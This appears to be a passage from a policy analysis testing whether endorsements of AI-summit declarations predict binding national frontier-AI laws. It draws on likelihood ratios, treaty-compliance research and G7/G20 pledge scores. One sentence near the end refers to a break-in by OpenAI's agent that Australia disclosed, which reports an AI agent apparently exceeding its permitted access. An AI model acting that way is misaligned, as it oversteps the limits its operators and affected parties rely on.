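| European Union | All four; September call (Commission) | Yes, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and withdrawal | Power to test since August 2026 | Proposed 2021; agreed December 2023; enforced from August 2026 |
| South Korea | All four | Yes, from 10²⁶ operations with two further conditions | Science ministry; 30 million won, mostly deferred | Safety institute with a basis in law | Passed December 2024; in force January 2026 |
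| Japan | All four; Paris Call | No | No fines | Institute issues testing guides | Promotion law passed May 2025 |
| United Kingdom | All but Paris; Paris Call | No | None | Yes, by agreement | Duty promised in 2024, not passed |
| Canada | All four; both autumn calls | No | None | Research institute, no power to compel | Bill introduced June 2022; died January 2025 |
| United States, federal | All but Paris | No | None for safety; separate export controls | Yes, by agreement | Reporting rule October 2023 to January 2025; bills pending |
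| California | None, as a state | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Attorney general; $1 million per violation | No | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 |
| New York | None, as a state | Yes, for large developers from 2027 | State authorities; $3 million for repeat violations | No | Signed December 2025 |
| China | All but Seoul | No specific duty; checks mainly on content | Cyberspace Administration; suspension and fines under other laws | Yes, before public release | In force August 2023 |
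| India | All four | No | None | Institute without power to compel | Permission rule dropped March 2024 |
| Australia | All four; September call | Planned | New regulator planned | Independent evaluation planned | Announced November 2026 |

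## Whether endorsing catastrophic risk predicts domestic policy

Endorsing a text on catastrophic AI risk predicts domestic policy if governments that endorsed one are more likely than those that did not to legally require their frontier developers to assess and reduce that risk. This can be true even if the text did not cause the law.

### How much a signature should change an estimate

Imagine 100 governments, 20 of which have a binding law:

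| | Binding law | No binding law |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the text | 16 | 16 |
| Did not endorse it | 4 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Without other information, the chance that a particular government has a law is 20%. If the government endorsed the text, the chance rises to 50%, because 16 of the 32 endorsers have one. Of the governments with a law, 80% endorsed the text, compared with 20% of those without one. Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 4, which measures the strength of endorsement as evidence of a law. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio gives even odds. A ratio of 1 would leave the estimate unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower it.

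Now suppose that 95 of the 100 governments endorsed the text, including 19 of the 20 with a law and 76 of the 80 without. Both shares are 95%, so the ratio is 1. Although nearly every government with a law endorsed the text, governments that endorsed it are no more likely to have a law than those that did not.

### The real figures

The EU has a single AI Act, so it makes sense to count it as one government alongside the 166 UN members outside it. The table is based on the assumption that a general duty on catastrophic risk is in force only in the EU and South Korea.

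| | Duty in force | No duty in force |
|---|---|---|
| Named in the Bletchley Declaration | 2 | 21 |
| Not named | 0 | 144 |

The likelihood ratio is almost 8, and a Bletchley endorsement raises the estimated probability that a country has such a duty from about 1% to about 9%. Endorsement therefore does predict domestic policy, but mostly because of the guest list. The British hosts invited governments that already had a stake in AI, and those are the governments most likely to regulate it. The ratio is also sensitive to single cases, and would fall to about 5 if one country outside the list turned out to have such a duty.

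A harder test is whether endorsements distinguish between governments that all take AI seriously. The next table covers the EU, South Korea, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States, China, India and Australia, using the launch list for the September call and the 10 November list for the Paris Call.

| Text | Endorsed, of the 2 with a duty | Endorsed, of the 7 without | Likelihood ratio |
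|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 2 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 2 | 5 | 1.4 |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| September call, 2026 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Among these nine, endorsing the Bletchley Declaration does not predict domestic policy. The 2025 Paris statement, which never mentions catastrophe, is a slightly better predictor than the Seoul statement, which describes severe risks in detail. All of these ratios are weak evidence, because a single country can change them substantially. If Australia passes its planned law, the ratio for the September call will rise from 1.75 to 4.

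### Why the comparison is difficult

Signing a text that almost every government accepts does not distinguish one government from another. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is the extreme case, with 193 signatories according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The Bletchley Declaration has far fewer signatories, but they include nearly every government with a large AI industry, so signing it does not distinguish among them either.

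The EU and South Korea were both working on AI laws before Bletchley, so in November 2023 the drafts would have been a better guide to their later policy than the list of signatories.

The leaders who endorse a text may also leave office before they can carry it out. Rishi Sunak, Joe Biden and Justin Trudeau had all left by spring 2025. An endorsement partly reflects the cabinet that made it, so it predicts policy less well once a new cabinet takes over.

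Most signatories have no frontier developers to regulate, so Rwanda's lack of a law is weak evidence that it was insincere at Bletchley. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no rules within its scope in South Africa, which withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 and then signed the September call. Eight jurisdictions in the study's sample had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention, but the study found that even this binding treaty gave them no duty aimed at general-purpose models.

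The likelihood ratio depends on how the EU is counted. The Bletchley Declaration names six EU members, but the other 21 have the same AI Act. If each member counts as a separate country and only the six named count as endorsers, the ratio falls from 8 to 2. Crediting the EU's endorsement to all 27 brings the ratio back to 8, but the 28 apparent successes then come from only two laws.

### Whether costlier acts say more

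An act is good evidence of a government's intentions if a government with different intentions would have had to give up a lot to do it. Endorsing a vague declaration requires giving up almost nothing, so refusals, opposing votes and public spending ought to be more informative.

Refusing to sign the Paris statement predicts domestic policy slightly better than endorsing catastrophic risk does. Of the nine governments, only the United States and Britain refused, and neither has a national duty in force. But Canada, Japan, India, China and Australia signed the statement and have none either. The United States and Britain also seem to have refused for opposite reasons, so a forecaster would have needed to know why they refused, as well as that they had.

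Votes against UN resolutions are worse predictors of domestic policy, because most of them concern other subjects. France voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command, yet the strictest frontier AI law in force applies to French developers. The American vote against the Scientific Panel's members was likewise a poor indicator of domestic law.

A testing body costs money every year. Both governments that impose a binding duty have one, but so do Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and India, so the ratio is only 1.4. This is probably because taxpayers pay for a testing body, while a binding law imposes costs on companies that can lobby against it. A government may even fund tests instead of legislating.

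### Do agreements change states or select them?

Political scientists have argued about a similar problem for decades. States comply with most of the treaties they join, and some scholars concluded from this that enforcement hardly matters. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states may choose treaties that are easy to keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music.

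Downs and colleagues measure difficulty by depth, which is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a trade agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each gains by cheating while the other complies. To deter cheating on a 5% cut, a country must threaten to retaliate for two periods. Even a threat to retaliate forever supports a cut of only about 37%. Deeper agreements therefore need stronger enforcement. As a real example of a shallow agreement, they cite the American-Soviet interim agreement of 1972, which froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels.

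By this measure, the Bletchley Declaration has almost no depth, because governments can comply fully without changing what they do. Their compliance is therefore very weak evidence of whether they would accept a binding rule.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the idea on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Countries that accept this article promise not to restrict payments for current transactions, such as imports. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, with one observation per country per year:

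| | Restricted payments | Did not restrict | Share restricting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had accepted Article VIII | 350 | 1,004 | 26% |
| Had not accepted it | 1,326 | 420 | 76% |

Acceptance is a useful predictor of open payments, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. But the share of countries with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before they accepted the article, and the IMF usually urged them to accept only after they had removed most restrictions. Von Stein used a statistical model that allows for unmeasured reasons for accepting, such as commitment to liberal economic policy. Acceptance still made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year without restrictions, but the effect virtually disappeared after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screens out unwilling states, because the effort of qualifying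 deters them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that intends to comply may still be tempted to break its commitment in a crisis, when its reputation is at stake. It may also start complying before it signs because it expects to be bound, so early change does not prove that the treaty was irrelevant. They criticised von Stein's model as unreliable and instead used matching, which compares similar countries that differ in whether they signed.

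Simmons and Hopkins began with 66 countries that had newly accepted the article and 1,634 six-year periods in which other countries, or the same countries earlier, had not accepted it. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66. In the year after acceptance, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with an uncertainty range of 3.9 to 43.1 points. Matching cannot rule out a hidden difference between the pairs. Simmons and Hopkins tried to measure political will using related policies, such as openness to foreign capital, which is a sensible but incomplete approach.

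A treaty that only screens its members can still predict their behaviour very well, so it matters little for prediction who is right. Accepting Article VIII predicts behaviour because countries usually had to change their policies first. AI summit hosts have not asked governments to do anything comparable before signing. If only governments that already required outside tests of frontier models could join a future agreement, its list of members would be far more informative than any list so far, even if the agreement changed nobody's behaviour.

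### What the G7 and G20 scores measure

Summit declarations are more like G7 and G20 pledges than treaties, so studies of those pledges are a closer comparison. The earliest study scored 209 economic and energy pledges made between 1975 and 1989 from −1 (the opposite happened) to +1 (complete fulfilment). The average was about 0.3, which Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, describe as roughly a third of what leaders promised. A later study found an average of 0.43 for 83 pledges that the United States and Canada made between 1988 and 1995 on the environment, debt and aid to Russia.

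Recent scores look much better, partly because the scale changed. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) reports a score of 75% for 425 pledges made between 1983 and 2013. That equals 0.5 on the old scale, and the old "third" equals 66% on the new one. Kirton and Cormier accept that the scores support "only a weak causal claim", since governments may keep a promise for unrelated reasons.

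In *G7 AI Governance*, Kirton (2025) puts average compliance with AI pledges at 92% and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. That average covers four pledges, including one to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", which scored 100%. In the G7's latest results, in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen's *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (2026), members' scores range from 95% for the EU to 65% for Japan, but those scores cover 20 of 148 pledges across all subjects. The pledge to help small firms adopt AI scored 88%. None of these scores measures whether a government would restrict a frontier developer.

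The G20's score is even less useful for predicting domestic policy, because every member got the same one. In 2023 the G20's leaders promised to promote international cooperation and further discussion of AI governance. The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave all 20 members 100%, including China, Russia and the United States. Under the scoring rules, even a verbal reaffirmation could count as promoting cooperation, and the evidence included a UN resolution adopted by consensus.

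### Tracking the AI summits' own pledges

Researchers have mostly checked the promises companies made in Seoul, which had a clear deliverable and a deadline. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a civil society tracker, published after the February 2025 deadline, in which six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) includes later signatories and reports that eight of twenty companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the safety framework they promised.

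There is no comparable scorecard for governments. CCG Delhi's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* points out that the New Delhi declaration set up no way to track its voluntary commitments. In 2026 the nonprofit Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to record what participants had agreed at all four summits and how far they had carried it out. This will be hard, because a commitment to act "as appropriate" gives no clear standard for judging whether a government has kept it.

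### The case for slow effects

Defenders of the summits can object that three years is too short a time to judge them, and that declarations work by creating institutions and expectations. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025), a memo written before the Paris summit, argued that the meetings had already moved AI governance up some countries' agendas. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* named three initiatives to build on: the companies' safety frameworks, the international scientific report and the network of safety institutes. All three still exist in some form, and a government that later decides to legislate can use their evidence, tests and staff.

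Non-binding texts have shaped binding law before. The EU's AI Act uses the definition of an AI system from an OECD recommendation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. But adopting a definition takes less political will than imposing a penalty. The summits are also poorly equipped to sustain pressure. In an update to the 2025 memo, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) wrote that the series' informal structures, host-set agendas and improvised secretariat limit its long-term influence on policy.

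The likelihood ratio cannot settle this dispute because it measures how well endorsement predicts policy, not whether the declarations influenced policy. If the declarations changed expectations everywhere, governments that endorsed them and governments that did not would be about equally likely to act, and the ratio would stay near 1. California may be an example, since it signed nothing but its law resembles the companies' Seoul commitments. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks of this kind before that summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes the Seoul commitments as drawing on them. California's legislators could have copied those frameworks directly.

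Australia's plan is equally ambiguous. It came three years after Bletchley, which fits a slow effect, but also two months after Australia disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agent, which is the more obvious cause. A law that took its thresholds or tests from a summit text, as the EU took its definition from the OECD, would be better evidence of a slow effect.
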